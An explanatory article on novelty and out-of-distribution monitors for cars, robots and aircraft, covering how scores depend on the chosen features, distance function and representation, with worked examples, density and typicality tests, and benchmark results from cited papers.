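# Measuring how unusual a camera or radar input is: why novelty scores depend on the features and the distance function

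## What does it mean to measure how far a sensor frame is from the training data?

A novelty monitor is a program that runs beside a trained perception or control system and checks whether the sensor input still resembles the system's training data. Engineers build these monitors for cars, mobile robots and aircraft because a neural network returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The monitor usually outputs one number per sensor reading. When that number passes a limit, the vehicle slows down, a simpler controller takes over, or a human operator is called.

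A frame, x, is one reading of a sensor at one moment, such as a camera image, a radar map or a lidar sweep. It is stored as a list of numbers, 307,200 of them for a grey-scale image of 640 by 480 pixels. A function f, usually a neural network, converts this list into a shorter one, f(x), called an embedding, whose entries are the features. Before deployment, engineers run the training frames through f and store the results, or a summary of them such as their average. At run time, a distance function compares f(x) with the stored data and returns a novelty score, which is higher the less the frame resembles the training data. If the score crosses a threshold, the system triggers the intervention.

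Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor of this kind for street scenes. Their stored frames are the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of city street photographs. Their f is the image encoder of a vision foundation model, a large network that others had already trained on a broad range of images. One of their simplest scores is the average similarity between the new embedding and all the stored ones. They set the threshold using a few familiar and a few unfamiliar samples.

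Only part of this is learned. Training set the weights inside f, though often for another task, such as matching pictures to captions, and a person chose that network. Once f is fixed, the data determine the stored embeddings. A program may fit parts of the distance function to the data, but a person decides what kind of function to fit. The threshold depends on measured scores and on how many false alarms the operator will accept, and the intervention is ordinary engineering. The training frames do not determine f or how to compare two of its outputs, so the same million road images are compatible with many embeddings and distances, which can rank new frames quite differently.

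The function f does not have to be a network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitor the inputs to a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their monitor computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It flags an image when any of the four falls in the extreme tails of the training images' values, for instance the outermost 1%. It should flag a badly overexposed image, but a van parked on the runway would barely change any of the four properties.

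### The shifted road and the child

The simplest choice is to skip the embedding and compare raw pixels by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose the store holds a frame of an empty road, 640 by 480 pixels, with grey levels from 0 to 255. The car drives down the same road again with its camera pointing slightly to the left, which shifts the picture sideways by three pixels. Sky and asphalt hardly change, but every lane marking, pole and tree trunk now falls on different pixels. If a tenth of the pixels change by 40 levels each, the squared distance is 30,720 × 1,600, or about 49 million, and the distance is about 7,000.

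With the camera back in its exact original position, a small child standing on the road 20 metres away would appear roughly 10 pixels wide and 25 tall at this resolution through an ordinary wide lens. If each of those 250 pixels differs from the asphalt by 80 levels, the squared distance from the stored frame is 250 × 6,400, or 1.6 million, and the distance is about 1,265. The shifted empty road is more than five times as far from the stored frame as the road with a child on it. For the two distances to be equal, the child would have to cover 7,680 pixels, or about 55 wide and 140 tall, which would put the child about four metres from the camera.

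These figures are illustrative, but the effect doesn't depend on them. A small object changes a few pixels a lot, a shift changes many pixels moderately, and a sum of squares weights every pixel equally. With these two frames, no threshold on pixel distance can flag the child without also flagging the shifted road. Storing the road at many offsets would bring the shifted frame closer to the training data, but it wouldn't move the frame with the child further away.

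People often don't notice when an image shifts by a pixel or two. In an experiment in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), participants compared image patches 256 pixels on a side and called them the same in 80.7% of responses when the shift was one pixel, 56.0% when it was two, and 26.7% when it was five. Measures that compare matching positions in two images tolerate shifts much less well. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested measures against human similarity judgments after shifting the reference images by two pixels out of 64. The scores of two traditional measures fell by more than 7 percentage points on one test and about 18 on a harder one. Scores for measures that use the features of a deep network fell by almost nothing on the first test, though one fell by 7 points on the second.

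Learned features fix much of the problem with shifts, but they don't solve the problem of detecting the child. A measure that scores well by ignoring the differences people ignore won't necessarily react to a change in 250 of 307,200 pixels.

*Minimum-Distortion Embedding* (2021), a work on representing data by short lists of numbers, calls Euclidean distance a poor global measure for images but an adequate local one. Two images far apart may still be alike, for instance when one is a shifted copy of the other, while two images close together are "surely similar". The shifted road is an example of the first claim. The child is a counterexample to the second, at least if "similar" means what a driver needs it to mean, because the two frames look alike but the car should stop for the child.

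### Rare, foreign, dissimilar, or about to go wrong

Part of the confusion lies in the word "unusual", which covers several questions with different answers.

One way to define a frame's distance from the training data is by how rarely similar frames occur there. A traffic sign that appears in three of a hundred thousand training images is rare. Yet a frame showing that sign will get a low novelty score if the score measures distance to the closest training frame, because one of those three is nearly identical to it. The same frame may get a high score if the score measures distance from the average training frame.

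Distance from the training data can also refer to where the frame came from. Researchers call a frame in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The frame itself doesn't always reveal its source. A second car with the same camera, on the same streets a week later, is arguably a new source, but its images may be indistinguishable from the old ones. Benchmarks simply label the held-out part of the training collection in-distribution and some other collection OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows how arbitrary the line can be. In its experiment, brightening a set of test images step by step lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, and the definition doesn't determine at which step the images became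 OOD.

The pipeline directly computes only the third property, whether the frame is unlike anything in the store. The result still depends on f and the distance function.

The passenger cares whether the system will get this frame wrong, which depends on the system. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that a given model handles correctly its "model scope", and a different network has a different scope even if it learned from the same data. Their classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, although each of those images is at distance zero from a stored frame. A frame can also be far from the training data in a way that doesn't matter to the task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, repeats an example from McAllister and colleagues in which a ground robot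 that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings enters one with black ceilings. The images are new, but the ceiling has no bearing on the task. How closely distance tracks error in practice has to be measured.

Safety engineers draw another boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside it. Training data can also fall outside this domain. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic images in their runway training set against the range of positions and angles they had specified for a landing approach, and only 7,868, about 64%, were within it. They discarded the rest before training. A monitor fitted to the full set would have treated many situations outside the intended domain as familiar.

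### Kinds of shift, and how researchers grade a monitor

Researchers divide departures from the training data into two broad kinds. A semantic shift changes what is in the scene, for example by adding a kind of object absent from training. A covariate shift, such as fog or nightfall, changes how the scene looks while the kinds of object in it stay the same. Formally, a covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x). Hodge and colleagues count both new classes and changes to the definition of existing classes as semantic shifts.

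The shifted road is a very mild covariate shift. The child is a semantic shift if the training data contained no children. If the data contained many children on pavements, the child on this road is not a new class of object, though the child's presence still matters. The distinction also affects how a vehicle should respond. Hodge and colleagues point out that it may have to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never encountered. A single novelty score can't separate the two kinds of shift, because either can raise it.

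To evaluate a monitor, researchers give it in-distribution and out-of-distribution frames and measure how well its score separates them. Keser and colleagues test each kind of shift separately. Their datasets for semantic shift include Lost and Found, which shows real hazards lying on roads in conditions that match Cityscapes. Those for covariate shift include a version of Cityscapes with synthetic fog.

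Nearly all such comparisons use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD frame gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution frame. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD frames that the monitor wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution frames, so a lower value is better.

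AUROC and FPR95 can differ greatly in how they rate the same monitor. With one encoder and the average-similarity score, Keser and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.94 on Lost and Found and 0.93 on street images with artificially inserted objects. The FPR95 was 0.24 on the first and 0.54 on the second, so at that threshold the monitor missed about a quarter of the frames with real hazards and more than half of those with inserted ones. AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. But a carmaker wouldn't want the FPR95 threshold either, because rejecting 5% of ordinary frames at ten frames a second means a false alarm every two seconds on average.

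The name FPR95 is also easy to misread because "positive" here means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD frame that the monitor let through. Much writing on safety uses the opposite convention. Hodge and colleagues, for example, use "false positive" for an ordinary frame that the detector rejects, which is a false alarm. A reader who confuses the two conventions will mistake missed hazards for false alarms.

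### From ALVINN to the safety case

The idea of driving more carefully when the input looks strange is more than thirty years old. ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) gave the network a second set of outputs to reproduce the input image. Training took about three minutes, during which a person drove a quarter to half a mile and the camera recorded several hundred images. Because the network had few internal units, it could reconstruct only images that resembled its training roads, so a poor reconstruction was a sign of an unfamiliar scene. This design retains the training data only in the network's weights, not in an explicit store of embeddings, and the score measures how far a frame is from what the network can reconstruct.

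Pomerleau tested it on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane, the type of road the network was trained for, and widened into an unfamiliar two-lane street. Reconstruction error closely tracked steering error, measured against a human driver's choices, with a correlation of 0.92. The system then used the score to set the vehicle's speed, driving faster where the reconstruction was better. It also ran several networks side by side, each trained for a different type of road, and steered with the one whose reconstruction was most accurate.

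This impressive result comes from one short stretch of road, and Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of internal units and the narrow range of training situations. A large network that can reconstruct almost any input would give a weaker signal of novelty.

Even this early monitor required a decision about how to measure distance. Pomerleau chose correlation over Euclidean distance to compare the image with its reconstruction, because overall brightness and contrast can differ between the two even on a familiar road, and correlation ignores those differences. He used his knowledge of roads and cameras to judge which images should count as the same. As a result, a mismatch purely in brightness or contrast can never raise the score, even if it matters for steering.

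Later mobile robots applied the same principle but responded to novelty in different ways. The outdoor robots in *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* could avoid novel places, or stop and ask for human help. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, to check the images from a robot that navigated by camera. In familiar kinds of environment, the robot relied on its neural network and moved 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. When the autoencoder flagged an image as novel, the robot went back to the safe behaviour and could collect new training data as it moved. Richter's thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, describes starting such a robot with no training and letting the range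 of familiar environments grow with experience. A corridor that triggers caution on the first visit may therefore not do so on the tenth.

Such monitors can now also support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers often have to produce one before a safety-critical system is approved. The argument holds only inside the operational design domain, so something has to detect when the system leaves it. Hodge and colleagues use OOD detection for this. They want developers to specify it in measurable terms, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, because no one can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". An alarm may call a human operator or start a fallback mode with reduced performance. It may also lead the developers to retrain the model and the detector later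 and revise the safety case.

The review criticizes the common mistake of reading a detector's accuracy as a level of safety, as though "out of distribution" meant "unsafe". A system can handle an unknown situation well, but outside its domain there is no guarantee that it will. Hodge and colleagues also describe a "feature gap", where a new kind of object shares its texture or shape with familiar ones, so a detector using those features has little basis for telling them apart. A measurable requirement doesn't remove that gap, because a detector can meet its specified rates on every object in the test set and still miss the next one if the chosen features make it look like the road.

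## Can an input be called typical without first choosing a representation?

A monitor that needed no features would have no feature gap, and probability seems to offer a way to build one. "Unusual" ordinarily means improbable, and a frame's probability seems to depend on roads and cameras rather than on an engineer's choice of network. Engineers could therefore fit a model to the raw training frames to estimate their density p(x), the probability per unit of volume around x, and flag any frame whose density falls below a limit λ. They could set λ so that 95% of ordinary frames have a density above it. Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of density scoring in 1994, and it appears to need neither an embedding nor a distance function.

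Scoring novelty by probability density often works badly on images, sometimes worse than guessing. Part of the problem comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space, which a better statistic can partly correct. The rest arises because density is probability per unit volume, and volume depends on the chosen representation, so no amount of data can fix it.

### A peak where no sample falls

In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, every coordinate varies independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each with mean 1, so r² is nearly always close to 1,000 and r is close to 31.6. About 95% of samples have a radius between 30.2 and 33.0. Samples almost never fall near the centre, even though the density there is e^500 (about 10^217)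 times higher than at radius 31.6.

The explanation is that probability is density times volume, and there is almost no volume near the centre. Halving the radius from 31.6 raises the density by a factor of about 10^163. It also shrinks the volume of a thin shell at that radius by a factor of about 10^301, which more than cancels the gain. (Distances between pairs of samples bunch together for related reasons.)

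Density scoring therefore gives its highest score to a point that the source never produces. If the Gaussian describes images, its centre is the average image, which is roughly uniform grey. A camera with a covered lens produces a similar image, and a monitor that flags only low-density inputs would not flag it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found much the same thing in real models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a neural network that computes an exact density for each image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 images left out of training averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the SVHN images averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300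 bits. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the SVHN images higher densities, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. Images of a single constant colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation fits the Gaussian picture. The house-number images in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, nearer the middle. Moving any image's pixels towards mid-grey also raised its density. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* adds that networks like Glow mostly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are not specific to their training images.

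The failure also occurs without deep networks. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Reversing the score would raise that AUROC to 0.98, but would lower the AUROC for photographs of faces from 0.77 to 0.23.

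### The typical set and its blind spots

If samples gather in a shell, a monitor could check whether a frame lies in the shell. Information theory has a definition that generalises the shell to other distributions. Let H be the entropy of p, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples. The typical set consists of the sequences x₁, …, x_N for which

| −(1/N) · [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)] − H | ≤ ε,

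where ε is a small constant. In words, the average log-density of the sequence is close to the average log-density of the distribution. When N is large enough, a sequence of independent samples falls in this set with probability greater than 1 − ε.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned the definition into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They compute the left-hand side for a batch of M new images, using the average over the training images as an estimate of H, and flag the batch if the result exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at a high quantile of the results for many batches drawn from held-out normal images. For a single sample from the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the left-hand side simplifies to ½ |d − r²|. With d = 1,000, genuine samples score about 18 on average and the centre scores 500, so the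 test rejects the flat grey image.

The guarantee applies to long sequences, but a monitor often has only one frame. Nalisnick and colleagues justify the single-image case by treating the dimensions of one image as the sequence, which works if the density factorises over them, as it does for the Gaussian above. Neighbouring pixels in an image of a road are strongly dependent, and Wang and colleagues know of no concentration result that covers distributions like those of natural images.

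Batch size also matters in the experiments. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and 100% of ten-image batches. A car could collect ten frames in a second, but they would be nearly identical images of one street, and the theorem requires independent draws. Wang and colleagues tried a single-image version, which flags an image whose log-density is far from the median in either direction. This raised one deep model's AUROC from 0.16 to 0.69 against SVHN but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.77 against faces, because low density was some of the evidence that the faces were unusual.

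Large batches don't always help either. A Glow model trained on photographs of faces gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same log-densities as faces, and the CIFAR-10 images' average log-density was even closer to H than the average for unseen faces. The test also assumes that the training images lie in the model's typical set. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, found that they often don't for a widely used family of image generators.

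Even with a perfect model, a typicality score can miss an extreme outlier. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the point (31.6, 0, 0, …, 0) has a first coordinate 31.6 standard deviations from the mean, which should happen less than once in 10^200 samples. But its radius is also 31.6, the typical value, so its typicality score is zero, better than nearly every genuine sample. The camera equivalent is a frame that is extremely unusual in one respect and unusually bland in every other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives a five-dimensional version of the point, (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), and attributes the problem to reducing a whole vector to its length. Osada and colleagues address this by encoding and decoding the full vector with an invertible network and measuring how much numerical errors distort the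 result, since those errors tend to grow as inputs get further from the training data.

Wang and colleagues offer a different repair, a white-noise test. A model goes through the pixel values of an image in a fixed order and predicts each from the ones before it. Subtracting the predictions and rescaling leaves a sequence of residuals. If the image comes from the training source, the residuals are white noise, meaning that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. In an unfamiliar image the predictions miss some of the structure, and the residuals stay correlated. The test adds up the squared correlations between residuals that lie l places apart:

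Q = d · (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²),

where d is the number of residuals and ρ_l is their estimated correlation at separation l. For independent Gaussian residuals Q is around L, and a large Q signals an outlier.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the white-noise test's advantage over typicality with an outlier whose residuals alternate between two numbers whose squares average 1. Typicality misses this outlier because its radius is right. But residuals two positions apart have a correlation of 1, so with 1,000 residuals the test statistic Q is at least 1,000. With a deep model trained on CIFAR-10, the white-noise test had an AUROC of 0.83 against SVHN and 0.97 against faces.

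But it doesn't catch (31.6, 0, …, 0). Each ρ_l is an average of products of two residuals, and when only one residual is nonzero, every product is zero. Q is then 0 and the point passes again. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for practically any score that reduces a frame to one number, some other distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores as the normal data, so the score does no better than chance against it. For density and typicality in the Gaussian case, you can build such a distribution by moving every sample onto the first axis without changing its radius. A new statistic that catches these samples will still have a blind spot somewhere else.

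Someone therefore has to decide which departures matter, and the white-noise test already depends on such decisions. For images, Wang and colleagues count only vertical correlations, because the others mostly add noise. The order of the pixels is also a choice. Shuffling the pixels of every image by the same rule would lose no information, but "l places apart" would then refer to different pairs of pixels.

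### What recoding does to density

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) suppose that the density is known exactly. A car's lenses, sensor and software turn an event in front of it into a list of numbers x. An invertible function f could turn x into another list, f(x), from which x can be recovered perfectly. Both lists record the same event, so if the event was abnormal, it was abnormal under both. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a continuous invertible recoding should not change which inputs an anomaly detector flags. Classification satisfies this principle, since a perfect classifier for x becomes a perfect classifier for f(x) if it first undoes f.

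Density does not satisfy it. When f stretches a region, the same probability spreads over more volume, and the density there falls. The change-of-variables formula says by how much:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands volume there. The Gaussian above already illustrates it. In ordinary coordinates its density peaks at the centre. Written as a radius and 999 angles, the same distribution has a density proportional to r^999 · e^(−r²/2) along the radius, which is zero at the centre and peaks at about 31.6. The grey image is the most normal point in one coordinate system and the most abnormal in the other.

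Trained models behave this way too. Glow computes an image's density by mapping the image to a point z in a space where the distribution is Gaussian, then multiplying the density at z by a volume factor. Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two factors separately in their 2018 experiments. House numbers had a slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 images in the z coordinates, as one would hope, but the volume factor reversed the order. The volume factor can't be the whole explanation, though, because a version of Glow with the same volume factor for every image still gave the house numbers a higher density.

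Le Lan and Dinh next describe a map that makes any density flat without losing information about any frame. It replaces the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, the share of the distribution that lies below it, then does the same for the second coordinate given the first, and so on. The result is uniform on a cube with sides of length 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so density scoring cannot rank the frames. Its log-density is 0 everywhere and its entropy is also 0, so every point passes the typicality test with a perfect score.

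They then show that changing the representation can produce any ranking. They choose a continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive number, to serve as the density each point should have. They keep every coordinate except the last, x_D, which they replace with the integral of p/s along that coordinate from 0 to x_D. The new map expands volume at x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the formula gives a density of p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). Changing one coordinate out of 307,200 is enough to swap the normal and abnormal regions for both density scoring and single-frame typicality.

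Some encoders are trained to give their outputs a standard distribution, usually a Gaussian, but this does not determine the novelty scores. Le Lan and Dinh show how to construct a recoding, for any two points in two or more dimensions, that swaps the points' densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The recoding makes the distribution uniform, rotates a small disc so that the points trade places, and then reverses the first step. Two encoders can therefore both produce perfectly Gaussian features from the same road data but rank the same two frames in opposite order of novelty.

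No engineer would use these contrived maps, but cameras apply a much simpler one. Suppose that over a day of driving the brightness of frames, measured in linear units of light, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 at every level, so no level is unusual. Most cameras, however, store a gamma-encoded value, y = x^(1/2.2), which gives dark tones a larger share of the scale. The density of y is 2.2 · y^1.2, which is 0.14 at y = 0.1 and 1.94 at y = 0.9, so dark frames now count as unusual. If the monitor flags the 5% of frames with the lowest density, it flags the darkest 5%. Under the opposite curve, x^2.2, it would flag the brightest 5%. The false-alarm rate is the same in both cases, but the encoding determines whether the alarms occur in dark scenes, such as tunnels, or in bright sunlight.

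With whole frames the effect adds up over pixels. If every pixel has y = 0.1 in one 640 by 480 frame and y = 0.9 in another, gamma encoding shifts the difference in their log-densities by about 810,000, or 2.64 per pixel, in favour of the bright frame, whatever their densities were in linear light. The surprising gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was about 0.75 per number, in the same units. The two frames are extreme, but they show roughly how much an ordinary file format can change a difference in log-density.

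Digital images are discrete, and relabeling a stored value doesn't change its probability, though it can change a density. But the probability still depends on how brightness was divided into stored values. If the camera rounds y to 256 levels, a level near 0.1 collects about 0.05% of the frames and one near 0.9 about 0.76%. If it rounded linear brightness instead, every level would collect 0.39%. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point about discrete data in general, where the outcome depends on which inputs one chooses to count as identical.

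The runway monitor of Dario and colleagues avoids this problem because it flags brightness values in the outermost tails of the training data, and the darkest 1% of images remain the darkest 1% under any gamma curve. But the rule treats only extreme values as unusual. If all the training flights took place at noon or at night, an image taken at dusk would have a brightness between the two groups, and the rule would not flag it.

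Le Lan and Dinh list other recodings that happen before any engineer sees the data, such as high-dynamic-range processing, downsampling, and the tuning of film and sensors to a reference picture called the Shirley card. Expressing radar power in decibels instead of on a linear scale is a similar recoding. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) shows, on a benchmark for searches at the Large Hadron Collider, that whether a particle collision counts as anomalous can also depend on the coordinates.

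### Stating the alternative

An input can't be called typical without first choosing a representation, because a density by itself never determines which frames are abnormal. An engineer can reject the principle of invariance and define "unusual" as low density in gamma-encoded pixels without making a mathematical mistake, but that definition already includes a choice of representation. This doesn't prove that density always fails.

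Zhang and colleagues dispute part of this. They think one would probably never draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples one took. The true density of a house number would then be zero, and it would stay zero under every smooth recoding that can be smoothly reversed. On this view, density scoring with a perfect model would work, and the SVHN result shows that the models were wrong. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive. Zhang and colleagues may well be right about two unrelated photo collections. Their argument doesn't hold on the road, because a child in front of the car is rare but possible in the source that produced the training frames. Both sides recommend specifying what kind of anomaly the monitor should find.

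In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) define density relative to a reference distribution µ. The score h(x) is the ratio of the data's probability to µ's probability in a tiny region around x, and x is anomalous if h(x) is at most some level ρ. They conclude that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ". Many popular methods implicitly assume that µ is uniform, including one that estimates density from the distances to the nearest stored points. A monitor that scores frames by nearest-neighbour distance therefore makes the same implicit assumption.

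Steinwart and colleagues also prove that finding the frames with h(x) > ρ is equivalent to telling two classes apart. For ρ = 1, the classes are training frames and frames drawn from µ, mixed in equal numbers, and the best possible classifier calls x a training frame exactly when h(x) > 1. If µ is uniform over pixel values, nearly every frame drawn from it looks like television static, so the ideal density-based monitor in pixel space is the one that best tells roads from static. There is no particular reason for that monitor to be good at finding a child. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, similarly prove that likelihood is the optimal detector if the OOD data are uniformly distributed. They then model density in the features of a trained network instead of pixels, which changes what "uniform" means.

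Once µ is explicit, recoding the data doesn't change the ratio, because the formula divides the data's density and µ's density by the same volume factor, which cancels. In the gamma example, if µ is uniform in linear light, h is 1 for every frame under either encoding. If µ is uniform in the encoded values, dark frames are unusual under either encoding. An engineer still has to decide which µ is right, but can argue for a choice.

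A likelihood ratio replaces the uniform background distribution with a realistic one. If the background matches the distribution of the anomalies, no other test detects more of them at the same false-alarm rate. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, by Zhang and Wischik, defends the ratio on such grounds as a principled method, not just a patch for density scoring. Wang and colleagues tested a version that used a generic image compressor as the background, on the theory that simple images have a high density under any model. With the same deep model as before, it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.16 to 0.86. With a model trained on the more varied TinyImageNet collection, it scored only 0.39 against CIFAR-10, worse than guessing. This version assumes that anomalies are simple images, which worked for SVHN's house numbers but not for CIFAR-10. For a car,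 the background would have to cover everything that might appear on a road, and nobody can sample from that distribution.

Another reply is that a representation is legitimate prior knowledge. Suppose an encoder outputs one number, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the training distances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 metres. No distance in that range is unusual when measured in metres, but if we take the logarithm, the density is proportional to the distance, so near obstacles are unusual. An engineer might prefer the logarithm because an error of one metre matters more at two metres than at ninety. That is a good reason, but it comes from knowledge of driving, not from the training frames. The example also shows that relevant features aren't enough, because somebody still has to decide the scale for each one. Le Lan and Dinh point out that their constructions still work when a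 representation contains only the information needed for the task, with one axis for each meaningful quantity.

### Diffusion models

Recent scores mostly come from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can generate new ones from pure noise. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares thirteen detectors on twelve pairs of image collections. Its own method, also called DUO, adds the network's error in restoring a noisy copy of the image to a measure of how strongly the network's internal features react to small disturbances. DiffPath, an earlier method, uses the path along which a diffusion model turns an image into noise. The table gives the AUROC on three of the pairs, with the training collection named first. CelebA consists of photographs of faces, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has more classes.

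| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | SVHN / CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.636 |
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.464 | 0.994 |
| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.887 | 0.328 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.996 |

The best current score therefore no longer fails on SVHN, though diffusion likelihood itself still does. DUO has the highest average over all twelve pairs, 0.897, but it is close to chance at separating CIFAR-100 from faces. DiffPath does well on that pair but falls far below chance at separating faces from house numbers. Choosing between them in advance therefore requires some idea of which inputs will appear.

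Javid and colleagues also prove that restoration error can rank outliers as more normal than the training data, even when the network removes noise as well as mathematically possible. In their example, normal data lie on two parallel sheets and outliers lie on the plane midway between them. Under heavy noise, it is impossible to tell which sheet a point came from, so the best guess is the middle. That guess is wrong for all the normal points but nearly right for the outliers, so the outliers have lower restoration error.

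The choice of representation still matters. Restoration error is a sum of squared pixel differences, the same measure by which the shifted road was further from the stored frame than the road with the child. The noise has equal strength in every coordinate, so gamma encoding changes which details the noise wipes out first. To choose the layer whose features DUO uses, Javid and colleagues rotate and flip a held-out set of normal images and take the layer that responds most reliably. This requires no OOD images, but it assumes that a layer that responds to rotated and flipped images will also respond to the OOD inputs that arrive later.

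Recent work still uses typicality, but in other spaces. *LACToS* (2026) applies it to regions of an image instead of whole images, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a typicality signal from the slope and curvature of a diffusion model's log-density. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues replace the single number with several measures of similarity, recorded at each stage of noise removal, which lets them tell kinds of shift apart as well as detect them. They observe that a few black pixels are plain in the input but nearly invisible in a network's later layers, while the slight changes made to an adversarial image to fool a network are nearly invisible in the input but plain in the later layers.

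Plain likelihood does sometimes work. For complexes of proteins and small molecules, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) found that a diffusion model's log-likelihood agreed closely with independent measures of how far each test set was from the training data. Across eight datasets, the log-likelihood also correlated strongly with how well a separate network predicted binding strength. Le Lan and Dinh's argument is compatible with such successes, but finding them requires testing each representation.

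## What happens to distances in thousands of dimensions?

Many monitors score a new frame by its distance from the stored embeddings, often from the closest one, without estimating a density. An embedding commonly has several hundred or a few thousand entries, and in that many dimensions nearly all distances can be almost the same.

In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a condition under which the nearest and farthest stored frames become almost equally distant from a new frame. Let D be the distance between a randomly drawn new frame and a randomly drawn stored one. Suppose that for some constant p > 0, the variance of D^p divided by the square of its mean shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. Then for any ε > 0, the probability approaches 1 that the farthest stored frame is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest.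 The theorem assumes a fixed number of stored frames.

The standard Gaussian meets this condition. The difference between two independent points in each coordinate has variance 2, and its square has mean 2 and variance 8. In d dimensions, the squared distance therefore has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). With p = 2, the ratio in the theorem is 8d/(2d)², or 2/d. When d = 1,000, distances average 44.7 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so even a stored frame five standard deviations closer than average is 89% as far away as the average one.

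Distances can become more alike as dimensions are added even when the coordinates are correlated. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million stored points with independent coordinates and found that the ratio of farthest to nearest distance fell from about 10 million in one dimension to 4 in twenty. The ratio fell almost identically in a data set where every coordinate was correlated with every other. But the theorem doesn't apply to points that lie on a line or a plane, however many coordinates describe them. Nearest neighbours are also still meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the new point falls inside one.

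When distances concentrate, a search engine's best match is hardly better than its worst. A novelty monitor, however, has to tell whether a new frame is further from the stored frames than ordinary new frames are. A narrow range of ordinary distances could make this easier, depending on how many coordinates the anomaly changes.

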